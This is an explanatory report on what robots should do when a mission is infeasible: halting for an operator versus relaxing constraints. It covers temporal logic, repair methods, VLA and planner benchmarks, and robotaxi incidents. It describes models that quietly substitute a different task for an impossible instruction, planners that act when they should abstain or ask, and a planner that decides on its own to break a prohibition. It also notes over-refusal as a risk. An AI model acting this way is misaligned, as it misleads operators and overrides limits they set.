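# When a robot's mission cannot be carried out as specified: halting for human correction or continuing under relaxed constraints

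## The choice a robot faces when no plan satisfies its mission

A mission specification is a formal statement of what a robot must achieve and what it must never do. Engineers write missions this way so that a planner, the program that chooses the robot's actions, can find a plan and prove that it meets the specification. A mission is infeasible when no plan available to the robot satisfies the specification in its model of the environment. The robot can then halt, suspending the mission and staying in a state meant to be safe until a person responds, or it can continue under a relaxation, a weaker specification that some plan does satisfy. Methods exist for both. The choice between them is partly a question of engineering and partly one of authority, because a relaxed mission is no longer the one a person gave.

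In a hypothetical hospital, a robot must bring medicine to ward A by 10:00, linen to ward B and meals to ward C, and it must never enter the isolation corridor. It sets out through the main corridor with a plan that satisfies the mission, but finds the way blocked. Two other routes remain. The isolation corridor would allow all three deliveries on time, while the service lift reaches only ward A, at 10:12. Neither route satisfies the mission. The isolation corridor breaks one of the four requirements and the lift breaks three, so a robot that simply counted violations would choose the route that the hospital staff would probably like least.

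Published examples are similar to this one. In *Towards Minimal Explanations of Unsynthesizability for High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit describe a robot told to start in a closet, carry meals from the kitchen to all patient rooms and stay out of every public room.

### Writing the mission in logic

A common language for such missions is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Its building blocks are statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the isolation corridor". As the robot moves, these change, and the run leaves behind a sequence of truth values. An LTL formula sorts the possible sequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Two operators do most of the work: $F\varphi$ ("eventually") holds if $\varphi$ is true now or at some later point, and $G\varphi$ ("always") holds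 if $\varphi$ is true at every point. The hospital mission, without its deadline, becomes

$$G\,\neg\text{isolation}\;\wedge\;F\,\text{medicine}_A\;\wedge\;F\,\text{linen}_B\;\wedge\;F\,\text{meals}_C$$

LTL can specify the order of events but not the time between them. For deadlines, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses related logics such as signal temporal logic, which adds time intervals to the temporal operators. For example, $F_{[0,T]}$ means "at some moment within the next $T$".

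The difference between the two operators affects which requirements a halted robot breaks. A robot parked outside the isolation corridor keeps the "always" rule for as long as it stays there. It has not yet broken the linen and meal goals, because "eventually" sets no time limit and only a robot that waits forever breaks them. The medicine goal fails at 10:00. An hour's wait therefore breaks only one requirement of the mission as specified, and anyone who thinks cold meals matter has to add a requirement for that too.

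Much goes wrong when people write the mission down. In their paper on *PsALM*, a toolchain for specifying robot missions, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues collected 441 mission requirements in natural language and found most of them ambiguous. Even "visit these three places in order" has several readings. Under the strictest one in their catalogue, a robot fails if it passes through the first place twice before reaching the second. A person who meant something looser can thus end up with a mission that excludes plans they would have accepted.

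The parts of an LTL formula also have equal priority. If four requirements are joined with "and", one false requirement makes the whole formula false. A person has to specify which constraints are hard, meaning the robot may not relax them on its own, and which are soft, meaning it may satisfy them in part or drop them at a stated penalty. One way to do this is to write two specifications. *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile, 2021) describes a version in which the robot's path must satisfy the hard specification and should satisfy the soft one if possible, at the lowest travel cost.

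This split is crude because it treats the soft specification as all or nothing. Suppose the hard specification contains the corridor rule and the soft one requires all three deliveries together. With the main corridor blocked, the soft specification cannot be satisfied, and the lowest-cost path that satisfies the hard one is to stay still. To get the medicine into the lift, the planner needs a violation cost, a number that measures how far a plan departs from the original specification.

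### How a planner looks for a plan

Tumova and colleagues describe the standard search in four steps. First, the planner translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and accepts exactly the endless runs that satisfy the formula. Second, it combines this automaton with a graph of the robot's possible moves. Each node of the combined graph records the robot's location and its progress on the mission, for instance "at ward A, medicine delivered, linen and meals outstanding". Third, the planner searches the graph for a lasso, which is a finite path leading into a loop that passes through an accepting state. Finally, it converts the lasso into a list of actions.

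If the graph contains no lasso, no sequence of moves in the model satisfies the formula. Deleting the main corridor from the hospital's graph has this effect, because every remaining path to wards B and C runs through the isolation corridor, and the formula excludes those paths.

### Four kinds of failure

Different faults can lie behind an infeasible mission, and they call for different repairs.

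A mission may contradict itself. The simplest case in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, by Raman and Kress-Gazit, consists of two orders, "Always not porch" and "Visit porch". No robot could obey both in any building, and logicians call such a specification unsatisfiable. Real contradictions are harder to spot. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, by Lignos, Raman and colleagues, describes a hospital assistant with four orders: never use the camera in a restricted area, avoid the lounge, start in a certain hallway, and always keep the camera on. The robot must switch the camera on as it sets out, but the hallway is restricted, and the only unrestricted room it could move into at once is the lounge. If it had started in the closet, it could have obeyed the other three orders by staying there with the camera on. Each order is reasonable, and the robot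 can't tell from the text which one the person would give up.

A robot's mission may be unrealizable. A robot that reacts to people and events needs a conditional specification: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the robot will meet certain guarantees. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) calls such a specification realizable if the system can enforce the guarantees for every environment behaviour that satisfies the assumptions. Engineers treat the problem as a game against the environment. If the environment has a winning strategy, called a counter-strategy, the specification is unrealizable, even though the robot might succeed on most days.

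Raman and Kress-Gazit give a small example. A firefighting robot starts on the deck of a house and must keep visiting the porch. If it senses a person, it may not move into the kitchen, and if it senses fire, it may not move into the living room. Person and fire never appear together. From the deck the robot can go only to the kitchen or the bedroom, and from the bedroom only back to the deck or on to the living room. If a person appears whenever the robot is on the deck and a fire appears whenever it is in the bedroom, the robot moves between the two forever and never reaches the porch. The specification allows this, although no real fire behaves that way. In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) write that missing assumptions about the environment are often the cause. Their method proposes assumptions that would exclude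 the counter-strategy, which the user can then check against what they intended.

A mission may be logically consistent and still be impossible for a particular robot in a particular place. In *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014) give an example with two objects. Object 2 must arrive at location 3 after object 1 is there, and object 1 must stay away from location 3 until object 2 arrives. Both requirements would be met if the objects arrived at the same instant, but the robot can move only one object at a time, so it has no plan. In their other example, which is closer to everyday robotics, a fast robot needs wider safety margins around the areas it must avoid, and those margins close a gap that looks open on the user's map.

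Authors draw this boundary in different places. Raman and Kress-Gazit use LTLMoP, a planning toolkit that writes the map into the formula, so they classify a patrol of two disconnected areas as unsatisfiable. In this report, it counts as a mission that the environment makes impossible, because the orders are not contradictory and a new door would fix the problem.

Last, a mission can become impossible after the robot has started on a valid plan. *INPROVF* (2025), a system that uses large language models to repair robot controllers, deals with controllers whose assumptions about the environment fail during execution. The hospital robot is an example, since it could set out because its specification assumed an open corridor. If the specification had allowed for any corridor being permanently blocked at any time, a planner would have rejected the mission as unrealizable before the robot left.

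A conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so when an assumption breaks, the formula no longer distinguishes good behaviour from bad. Raman and Kress-Gazit demonstrate the extreme case with an assumption that no environment can meet (a whistle that both sounds and does not sound). The synthesis program returns a formally correct controller under which the robot stays on the porch indefinitely.

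Whether waiting helps also depends on the kind of failure. A blocked corridor may clear by itself, but when the mission is contradictory, waiting helps only if a person rewrites the orders in the meantime.

### From halting to the robot's own judgement

The most cautious response is for the robot to halt, report that it has no plan, and wait for the operator, the person with authority to correct it during the mission. Kim and colleagues complain that the planning methods of their time reported only that the specification was not satisfiable, so the user had no idea why it had failed or what the robot could do instead.

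Their remedy is for the robot to halt, explain the failure, and offer feasible plans as close as possible to what the user seems to have wanted. The user then picks one. *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (2023) uses a dialogue for the same purpose. In the hospital, the robot would stop at the blockage, propose taking the lift, and tell the operator that the medicine would be twelve minutes late and that the linen and meals would not arrive.

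A third possibility is for people to approve, before the mission, which requirements the robot may relax and how far. In Kamale and colleagues' method, users specify before planning which tasks the robot may skip or replace and at what penalty. One of their rules lets the robot replace one time unit at region P1 with two time units at region Q1. If the hospital had agreed in advance that this medicine may arrive up to 15 minutes late and that linen and meals can wait for a later run, the robot could take the lift without asking anyone.

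In the most autonomous case, the robot decides for itself which constraints to relax. Nobody has listed the permitted departures, so the planner picks whichever scores best and may send the robot through the isolation corridor.

Actual systems do not always fit into one of these groups. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a vehicle planner that first looks for a trajectory satisfying every rule. If that fails, a second planner finds the trajectory that violates the rules least, in order of priority, so that the vehicle can keep going. People set the priorities, and the planner determines which rule to break on a given stretch of road. Because such a manoeuvre is an intentional violation, the paper adds that a control instance, such as a safety operator or an automated verification system, should approve it.

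### The short case for halting, and for continuing

One argument for halting is that the specification leaves out the reasons for its rules. The robot has a rule about the isolation corridor but no record of why it exists. If the rule protects patients from infection, crossing the corridor is far worse than delivering linen late. If someone added it last week while the floor was drying, crossing is harmless. A nurse could tell the robot which is true in seconds. Menghi and colleagues found that most written requirements are ambiguous, which gives this argument some support, though their finding concerns the wording of missions and does not measure the harm that follows from a bad guess. Halting is also easier to reverse. After waiting five minutes, the robot can still take the lift and deliver the medicine five minutes later, but it cannot undo a trip through the isolation corridor. When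 the fault is visible before departure, stopping causes little disruption. Lignos and colleagues design their system around "failing fast", which means reporting errors before execution.

The argument for continuing is that an all-or-nothing planner gives up parts of a mission that the robot could still complete. Kamale and colleagues describe a robot that must collect data in two regions and upload it at one station, then collect data in a third region and upload it at another station. An obstacle cuts off the second station. A planner that requires the full mission returns no plan, so the user also loses the data from the first two regions, which the robot could still have collected and uploaded. Similarly, the hospital robot that waits at the blockage neglects ward A, which it could still have served. Patients bear the consequences of waiting even when it breaks no rule, and the operator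 may be slow to answer or absent. In traffic, stopping can itself be dangerous, which is why automated driving has the concept of a minimal risk condition, a stable state that a vehicle enters to reduce risk when it cannot or should not continue its trip.

In the hospital, the arguments for halting and for continuing are mostly about different routes, so a person can accept both. Halting is attractive because the robot might otherwise use the isolation corridor, where a wrong guess could hurt people who had no say in it. The lift makes continuing attractive, since taking it breaks no prohibition and gets the medicine to ward A twelve minutes late. It is harder to agree on who should decide, and how far in advance, whether a twelve-minute delay is acceptable for this medicine.

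## How a robot detects infeasibility, and how it can be mistaken

When a planner reports that no plan exists, it has usually checked every possibility in a finite model. In a fixed environment, it searches for a lasso. In an environment that can react, it computes the winning states, from which the robot can keep its guarantees whatever the environment does within the assumptions. If the starting state is not a winning state, the specification is unrealizable.

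Lignos and colleagues distinguish two forms of failure. In a deadlock, the robot reaches a state from which every move breaks a rule. In a livelock, it can follow the rules forever but never reaches one of its goals. Some deadlocks have a short proof. The program writes the rules for the first $d$ steps as one formula of true-or-false variables and gives it to a solver. If no values satisfy the formula, the robot cannot obey its rules for even $d$ steps. A livelock takes more work to prove, since a goal that is out of reach in ten steps might be reachable in eleven.

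### What the proof leaves open

Such a proof holds for the model, which consists of a map, a list of the robot's skills and assumptions about its surroundings. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) gives an example in which the list of skills is too short. A robot must travel from an assembly area to a loading area without sharing a region with an obstacle. Its only travel skill leads through an aisle. The user assumed that the obstacle would stay in a parallel walkway, but it moves into the aisle, so the planner finds no plan. The robot could drive along the walkway, which is now empty, but it has no skill for that route.

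False infeasibility occurs when a mission that is possible in the building is infeasible in the robot's model. Such gaps in the model are normal because nobody can work out every feasible skill beforehand, so the user supplies enough skills for the conditions they expect.

An outdated map has the same effect. If porters clear the hospital's main corridor but the robot's map still marks it as blocked, the planner will keep reporting that the linen cannot reach ward B. Vocabulary can also be the cause. In a user study by Lignos and colleagues, fourteen people gave orders to a simulated bomb-disposal robot. When told to "walk", the program replied that it did not know how, because nobody had connected that verb with the movement skill. Users found that "go" and "move" worked.

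The opposite error is to carry on with a mission that is impossible. For example, a person sends a robot to fetch a plate from the kitchen when the plate is in the lounge, and the robot searches the kitchen indefinitely or brings something similar. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people misremembered where an object was in about one of seven trials, so orders like this are probably common.

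Their benchmark covers both errors. It uses simulated robots that navigate through panoramic images of real buildings. Each feasible instruction is paired with an infeasible one, in which a language model has replaced the target with a plausible object that is absent from the room. An image-recognition model then checked every panorama of that room to confirm the absence. The robot has to reach the room, search it, and either identify the object or report that it is not there. Failing to see the object from the doorway is weak evidence that it is absent, because it may be behind furniture.

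An episode scores zero unless the robot reaches the right room and makes the right decision. If it does both, the score depends on how much of the room's contents the robot saw, and it falls if the search was much shorter or longer than a reference search. Out of a nominal 100, two agents based on language models scored 1.0 and 1.5, an agent trained on example routes scored 4.2, and the method that Su and colleagues propose scored 6.1. Because the factors multiply, a low total could mean that robots got lost or that they gave up early. The paper reports, however, that the baseline agents often searched too little and stopped too soon. According to the paper, this is because many search routes are reasonable and nothing in the training examples marks when a search is complete.

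### Finding the cause and reporting it

Fainekos (2011), in *Revising temporal logic specifications for motion planning*, asked for two things when planning fails: the reason the specification cannot be satisfied in this environment, and a way to modify it so that it can. The second request leads to the minimal revision problem, which is to find the smallest change that makes the mission feasible.

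To find out why a mission is infeasible, Raman and her co-authors look for a minimal core, a set of requirements that can't be met together but can be if any part is removed. Lignos and colleagues illustrate it with three orders: don't go to the kitchen, visit the kitchen, and always keep the camera on. The core contains only the two kitchen orders.

One way to find a core is to take a single unreachable goal and remove the robot's safety rules one at a time, running the planner after each removal. If the goal becomes achievable, the rule belongs to the core and goes back in. Otherwise, the rule is irrelevant and stays out. The program also records how each sentence became a formula, so it can trace the core back to the user's own words and present the conflict in English.

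This works well for contradictions but less well when the world has changed. In the hospital mission, the procedure would take one delivery, say the linen, and report that it conflicts with the ban on the isolation corridor. That is correct for the current map, but the two requirements were compatible until something blocked the main corridor. The explanation lists only requirements. The definition of a core holds the assumptions about the environment fixed, so an outdated assumption can never appear in it. An operator who reads only this explanation might lift the ban when it would be better to send someone to look at the main corridor.

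The explanations have two other limits. They cover one goal at a time, so in the meal-delivery mission the program explains why the robot cannot serve the first patient room and does not address the other five. They also cover only logical causes, so the method does not report when the vehicle cannot physically make a turn.

Unrealizable missions are harder to summarise because the explanation has to include what the environment might do. Lignos and colleagues turn the explanation into a game in which the user plays the robot and the program plays the environment. With the orders "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", the program moves the person into the kitchen. When the user tries to follow, the program blocks the move and displays the rule that forbids it. The user can then drop the kitchen rule or add an assumption that the person never goes there. Either change makes the specification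 realizable, but the consequences differ.

### Changing an assumption or changing a requirement

A reactive specification has the form $\varphi_e \rightarrow \varphi_s$, where $\varphi_e$ contains the assumptions about the environment and $\varphi_s$ contains the robot's guarantees. Weakening $\varphi_s$, for example by dropping the kitchen rule or accepting late medicine, makes the robot's task easier.

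Weakening the assumption $\varphi_e$ makes the task harder, because the robot must meet the same guarantees under more kinds of environment behaviour. Engineers call this assumption relaxation, although it leaves the person's requirements unchanged. It cannot make an infeasible mission feasible, but it can show that a mission that looked feasible depended on a false belief.

Adding an assumption makes the task easier, but the guarantees no longer hold if the assumption is false. Meng and Kress-Gazit describe an earlier recovery method by Wong and colleagues that adds such assumptions. In the aisle example, it would ask the user to promise that the obstacle will repeatedly leave the aisle, and the robot would then wait for a gap. Waiting is reasonable if the obstacle is a person, but if it is a pallet that nobody plans to move, the robot waits forever without violating its conditional specification.

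### Recovering with a new skill

Meng and Kress-Gazit weaken the broken assumption and leave the guarantees unchanged. If the mission then has no plan, their program looks for new skills. They demonstrated this in a mock factory on a Stretch, a mobile robot with an arm. The robot must take a full cup to an assembly table and an empty cup to a loading table, and it may not carry an empty cup into the assembly area. The specification assumes that the cup becomes full only on the loading table and empty only on the assembly table.

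During the run, the robot was halfway to the assembly area with a full cup when a keyboard input changed the cup's status to empty. For each change in the world, a monitor takes the previous state, the skill in progress and the new state, and a solver checks whether the three together break an assumption. In this case they did, and the program stopped the movement.

The program then rewrote the assumption in 0.4 seconds. If the old assumption was "always $\psi$", the new one is "always $\psi$ or $r$", where $r$ describes exactly the transition the monitor observed. It also made the robot's current position the new starting point and put the interrupted goal first.

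With the corrected assumption, the mission was unrealizable. Carrying on would have brought an empty cup into the assembly area, and no existing skill started from where the robot stood. The repair step therefore randomly changed where existing skills could begin or where they ended until the specification became realizable. A motion planner must confirm that the robot can physically perform a suggested skill. If it cannot, the search excludes that skill and continues. After 10.7 seconds, the search produced two short moves back to the loading area by another route.

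Computing a new strategy took 1.4 seconds. The robot drove back, put the cup on the loading table and stayed still until the cup was full again. The specification requires nothing else while the cup is empty, so the robot was carrying out its original mission in full and needed no correction, though a bystander might have thought it had halted.

The whole recovery took about 12.5 seconds. A stone placed where the robot was going to put a block delayed it by about 17.5 seconds, and a cone in its path delayed it by about 98 seconds, during which it had no valid strategy. If the program finds no suitable skill, it ends the mission and informs the user. The program also cannot help if the robot is already breaking a safety rule, for instance because the obstacle has entered the aisle while the robot is in it, or if the robot's motors and localisation are not good enough for it to perform the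 new skill reliably.

This single demonstration, in which a motion-capture system tracked every object, shows that the steps work together but does not give a failure rate. Ordinary sensors would add an untested risk, since if they misread a cup, the error would enter the model as fact. New skills may also be flawed, because the program checks them only against the written rules. If the staff never wrote down that the walkway is for pedestrians, a route along it would pass every check.

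### Faster repair with a language model

Random search becomes too slow as the model grows. *INPROVF* replaces it with suggestions from a large language model, OpenAI's o1-preview in the experiments. The language model first translates the map and the robot's current strategy into plain English. It then receives the task, the existing skills and the broken assumption, and may propose only new skills, not changes to the task.

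The program checks each suggestion formally by adding the skills to the specification, relaxing the broken assumption and testing whether the result is realizable. If it is not, the program turns the counter-strategy into a short comment and asks for another suggestion, up to five times. In the cup example, one rejected suggestion sent the robot into the region containing the cone, and another never returned the empty cup to the loading table. In its comments, the program named the rule or goal that each suggestion failed to satisfy.

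The evaluation covered twelve assumption violations in four settings, including a laundry room with a broken folding table and a swarm of robots patrolling an emergency department. Of the 36 runs, 35 (97.2%) produced a valid repair. The success rate fell to 72.2% without the formal comments and to 55.6% without the plain-English translation. In the small factory model, the average time was 92 seconds, compared with 144 seconds for the older method. In the three larger settings, the older method never finished within its limit of 3,000 seconds, and in one case without a limit it ran out of memory after more than five hours.

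The speed comparison is uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because the language model runs on heavily optimised hardware and the older program does not. Twelve violations is also a small sample. The division of labour is more convincing than the timings, because a bad suggestion wastes time but does not reach the robot unless it passes the check. The check relies on a model of the building, so its guarantee holds only as far as that model is accurate.

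### Robots that compute no proof

Many newer robots have no formal specification. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. It has no step that could prove that no plan exists, so experiments are needed to find out whether it reacts to an impossible instruction.

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight such models on simulated tabletop tasks in *ConflictVLA-Bench*. They wrote 1,413 instructions that could not be carried out because they contradicted themselves, named an absent object, assumed a false spatial relation or demanded something physically impossible. They paired each with a valid instruction that used the same scene and starting position. The table gives their results in percent. The last column shows how far the gripper approached the original object, relative to the successful run, and covers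 only cases where the model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the impossible one.

| Model | Completes the task, valid instruction | Completes the original task, impossible instruction | Approach to the original object in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 68.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 71.1 | 64.0 |
| π0 | 93.1 | 57.6 | 68.8 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 | 74.1 |
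| π0.5 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 58.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 67.7 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0 | 69.1 | 67.4 |
| UniVLA | 84.1 | 59.5 | 70.2 |

Six of the eight models completed the original task in more than half of the runs with an impossible instruction. With self-contradictory instructions, π0.5 did so in 93.8% of runs, close to its 95.0% with valid ones. Some of these runs may be close to what a person who misspoke had wanted. Even so, the robot replaced the mission it was given without telling anyone and without any limit on what it could substitute.

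A robot that fails to complete an impossible task has not necessarily refused it. Hou and colleagues use the term "Failed Persistence" for runs in which the robot keeps pursuing the original task and then misses the grasp or drifts off course. OpenVLA has the lowest completion rate under impossible instructions, but its gripper still covered more than two thirds of the usual approach in its failed runs, so the low rate is not good evidence of caution. Results varied widely around the averages, and the models had no separate way to signal a refusal. Hsieh and colleagues have trained a VLA model to detect false premises and to answer with a clarification or correction before it acts.

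Many robots use a vision-language model to plan at a higher level than individual movements, and such a model can at least reply in words. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models on 6,069 instructions, each paired with a photograph, for which the right response was to withhold action or ask. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so in 39.0% of cases and the worst, Qwen 3.5 27B, in 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, reached 16.5%. More reasoning effort lowered the rate in the GPT-5.4 family, possibly because it gave the models more room to construct a workaround.

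These rates cover more than impossible missions. About 31% of the instructions are unclear rather than infeasible, such as "Move that over there". Another 16% ask for something that is already the case, such as turning off a monitor that is off, and a temporal-logic planner would count that goal as achieved. The benchmark also uses single images. When GPT-5.4 proposed looking around for an object that was not in view, Yeke and colleagues counted this as a failure to abstain, whereas Su and colleagues require such a search before a robot may report that something is missing.

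Prompting can greatly change how often the planners abstain. On 1,000 of the tasks, adding an explicit instruction to abstain when appropriate and a few examples raised the abstention rate of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 18.2% to 93.6% and that of GPT-5.4 Mini from 15.4% to 88.6%. But abstaining is the correct response to every task in the benchmark, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often the same prompt would make a planner refuse feasible tasks.

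Prompting a model to check for infeasibility may also make it worse at feasible tasks. When Hou and colleagues told the VLA models to check the premises first, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often under impossible instructions, but its success with valid instructions fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted these two models in general, and no model improved on all the measures of behaviour. VLA models and planners are different systems, so the planners may do better, but a test that leaves out feasible instructions cannot show whether they do.

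### What to repair before weakening the mission

A contradictory mission, such as one that tells a robot to both visit and avoid the kitchen, needs new requirements because neither a better map nor a new skill can resolve the contradiction. With most other diagnoses, there are other fixes to try before changing the requirements.

If the planner fails because of a blocked passage or a missing object, the robot should look again, or someone should check the map. This takes little effort, and the mission may be feasible as written. If an assumption has failed, the program should correct it and plan again under all the requirements. If that planning fails because no skill covers the robot's position or the open route, the next step is the kind of repair that Meng and Kress-Gazit and *INPROVF* describe. If a counter-strategy depends on absurd behaviour by the environment, the specification needs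 an extra assumption, which a person should confirm.

For the hospital robot, this means checking whether the main corridor is still blocked, and then whether there is a route to ward B that its list of skills omits. The choice between the lift and the isolation corridor arises only if the main corridor is still blocked and no such route is found.

These attempts take time, and the medicine is due at 10:00. A planner that searches its whole model without finding a plan has proved that none exists in that model, but if a random search runs out of time or a language model's five suggestions all fail, a suitable skill may still exist. The robot should then report that it found no repair in the time allowed, so that the operator does not assume the mission is impossible.

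## Halting, and when a stopped robot is safe

After reporting that it has found no plan, a robot can halt while it waits for an answer. A halted robot holds a state meant to be safe, sends the operator a request and keeps its record of progress so that it can resume the mission after a correction. It need not be motionless. A halted drone hovers, and a halted ship may run its engines to hold its position against a current.

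### Emergency stops, aborted missions and minimal risk conditions

An emergency stop deals with an immediate danger. If a nurse sees the hospital robot about to roll over a patient's foot and presses the red button, the robot brakes wherever it is, even in a fire door or the middle of a ramp. When the robot halts for human correction instead, it has time to choose where to stop.

Aborting ends the mission rather than suspending it. The robot might return to its charging station with the linen still on board, and if the operator answered an hour later, somebody would have to assign a new mission.

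In automated driving, the manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, such as pulling onto the shoulder, has its own risks. Once on the shoulder, the car can halt and wait for instructions. German law requires a driverless car to enter a minimal risk condition when it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule.

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, the engineering association SAE International's standard for levels of driving automation. A level 4 system must be able to reach this condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. It is less clear how safe the condition has to be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that he has argued for four years that the concept needs a minimum standard of safety. Without one, a company could describe almost any stationary car as having reached a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car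 belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

### What the argument for halting assumes

The argument for halting has four premises: a safe state exists, the robot can reach it without doing harm, the state stays safe throughout the wait, and a competent person will answer. The third premise requires $W \le H$, where $H$ is how long the state stays safe and $W$ is how long the robot waits. The robot can often estimate $H$ from its battery and surroundings. It usually has much less information about $W$, which depends on people and on how many other robots are waiting for them.

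Spacecraft come close to the ideal of having a safe state in which to halt. When a probe's computer detects a serious fault, it enters safe mode: it switches off equipment it does not need, keeps its power and temperature stable, points an antenna towards Earth and waits. The probe blocks no traffic and usually has nothing nearby to hit, so the main drawback is lost observations. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. A signal took about nine hours to travel to Earth and back, and normal science operations did not resume until 7 July. The team judged that the missed observations did not affect the mission's main objectives.

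If the same fault had occurred during the flyby on 14 July, safe mode would have protected the spacecraft just as well as it did on 4 July. But the spacecraft would have missed far more valuable observations, because it could not stop at Pluto and wait. For the days of the flyby, the controllers used a different mode, in which the spacecraft would try to correct a fault and rejoin its schedule without waiting for Earth.

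An underwater vehicle can end up with no safe state. In open water, an uncrewed research submarine can drop a weight, float to the surface and radio for collection. Under an ice shelf, the same response pins it against the underside of the ice, where nobody can reach it. British researchers lost Autosub2 beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica in 2005. Stopping to wait wherever it meets a problem would not protect a vehicle under the ice. The nearest thing it has to a safe state is open water, perhaps many kilometres back, so its planners have to reserve enough energy for the return before it goes in.

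**The robot can reach it.** On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). According to Cruise's recall notice the following month, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed still.

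Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case, the manoeuvre towards a minimal risk condition caused the harm, and staying in the lane would have been safer. One collision is not enough to estimate how often such errors happen, but it shows that a robot needs accurate information about its surroundings to stop safely, and that the event that triggers the stop may be the one its sensors have misread.

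**The state stays safe.** Heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 trapped dozens of Waymo robotaxis near San Francisco's Presidio. Some lost power and needed towing, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in the incident registry The Machine Record. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the strandings led the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, to contact the state government. These cars were stuck in traffic and had not halted to wait for help, but the same battery limit applies to a car that has. Once its battery is empty, the car cannot move even if an operator gives the correct answer.

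Flooding can also make a stopping place unsafe. On 18 November 2026, a storm stranded at least five Waymo cars on flooded streets in San Francisco, according to the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One stood in the lane with the shallowest water, which other drivers needed. A passenger in another car said that it stopped at a completely flooded intersection and that the company's operators tried for half an hour before they moved it remotely into the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes a third car in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, with other drivers steering around it.

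Refusing to drive into deep water was probably right. Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after some drove onto flooded roads in Texas. But stopping at the water's edge during a storm is only a temporary solution. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next forecast storm. A depot is a far better place for a car to wait than the edge of a flood with a passenger on board, although people who wanted a ride that day had to find another way to travel.

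**A competent person answers.** Waymo's cars can request advice from remote assistance agents. In a letter published by Senator Edward Markey's office (2026), the company writes that agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits. The car usually resolves the question before the agent replies, and it can reject the agent's advice. Tesla's letter in the same collection says that if everything else fails, its operators may drive the car directly at no more than 10 mph, for instance to get it out of a bad position.

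Neither company's description guarantees that the answer will be right. Every company that Senator Edward Markey surveyed claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office reports that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The average wait of a few seconds also describes ordinary days, but a robot that halts needs to know how long the wait will be when many others have halted for the same reason.

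### When many robots need an answer at once

Suppose that 20 operators serve a fleet and each request takes 30 seconds. One operator clears two requests a minute, so together they clear 40. If 60 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after 30 minutes 600 requests are waiting. A new one then has to wait for all of those ahead of it:

$$W = \frac{600}{40} = 15 \text{ minutes}$$

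Every operator is still working as fast as before. A delivery cart parked in an alcove can wait 15 minutes without trouble, but a drone with only enough charge to hover for 10 minutes cannot.

The queue also outlasts the surge. If arrivals fall to 30 a minute after that half hour, the queue shrinks by only ten a minute and takes another hour to clear.

Robots that resolve their own questions while they wait make the system look more robust than it is. Suppose the same fleet sends 180 requests a minute but withdraws 80% of them before an operator answers. Only 36 a minute need a person, and 20 operators can handle 40. If an unfamiliar situation reduces the share of withdrawn requests to 60%, 72 a minute need a person, and the operators fall behind by 32 a minute even though the robots send no more requests than before.

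These figures assume that requests are independent and that operators answer them in order of arrival. But a stopped car may block the car behind it, which then sends its own request. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the San Francisco blackout. He points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Order of arrival is also a poor rule when one car is stopped on an empty side street and another is in front of an ambulance.

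### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area.

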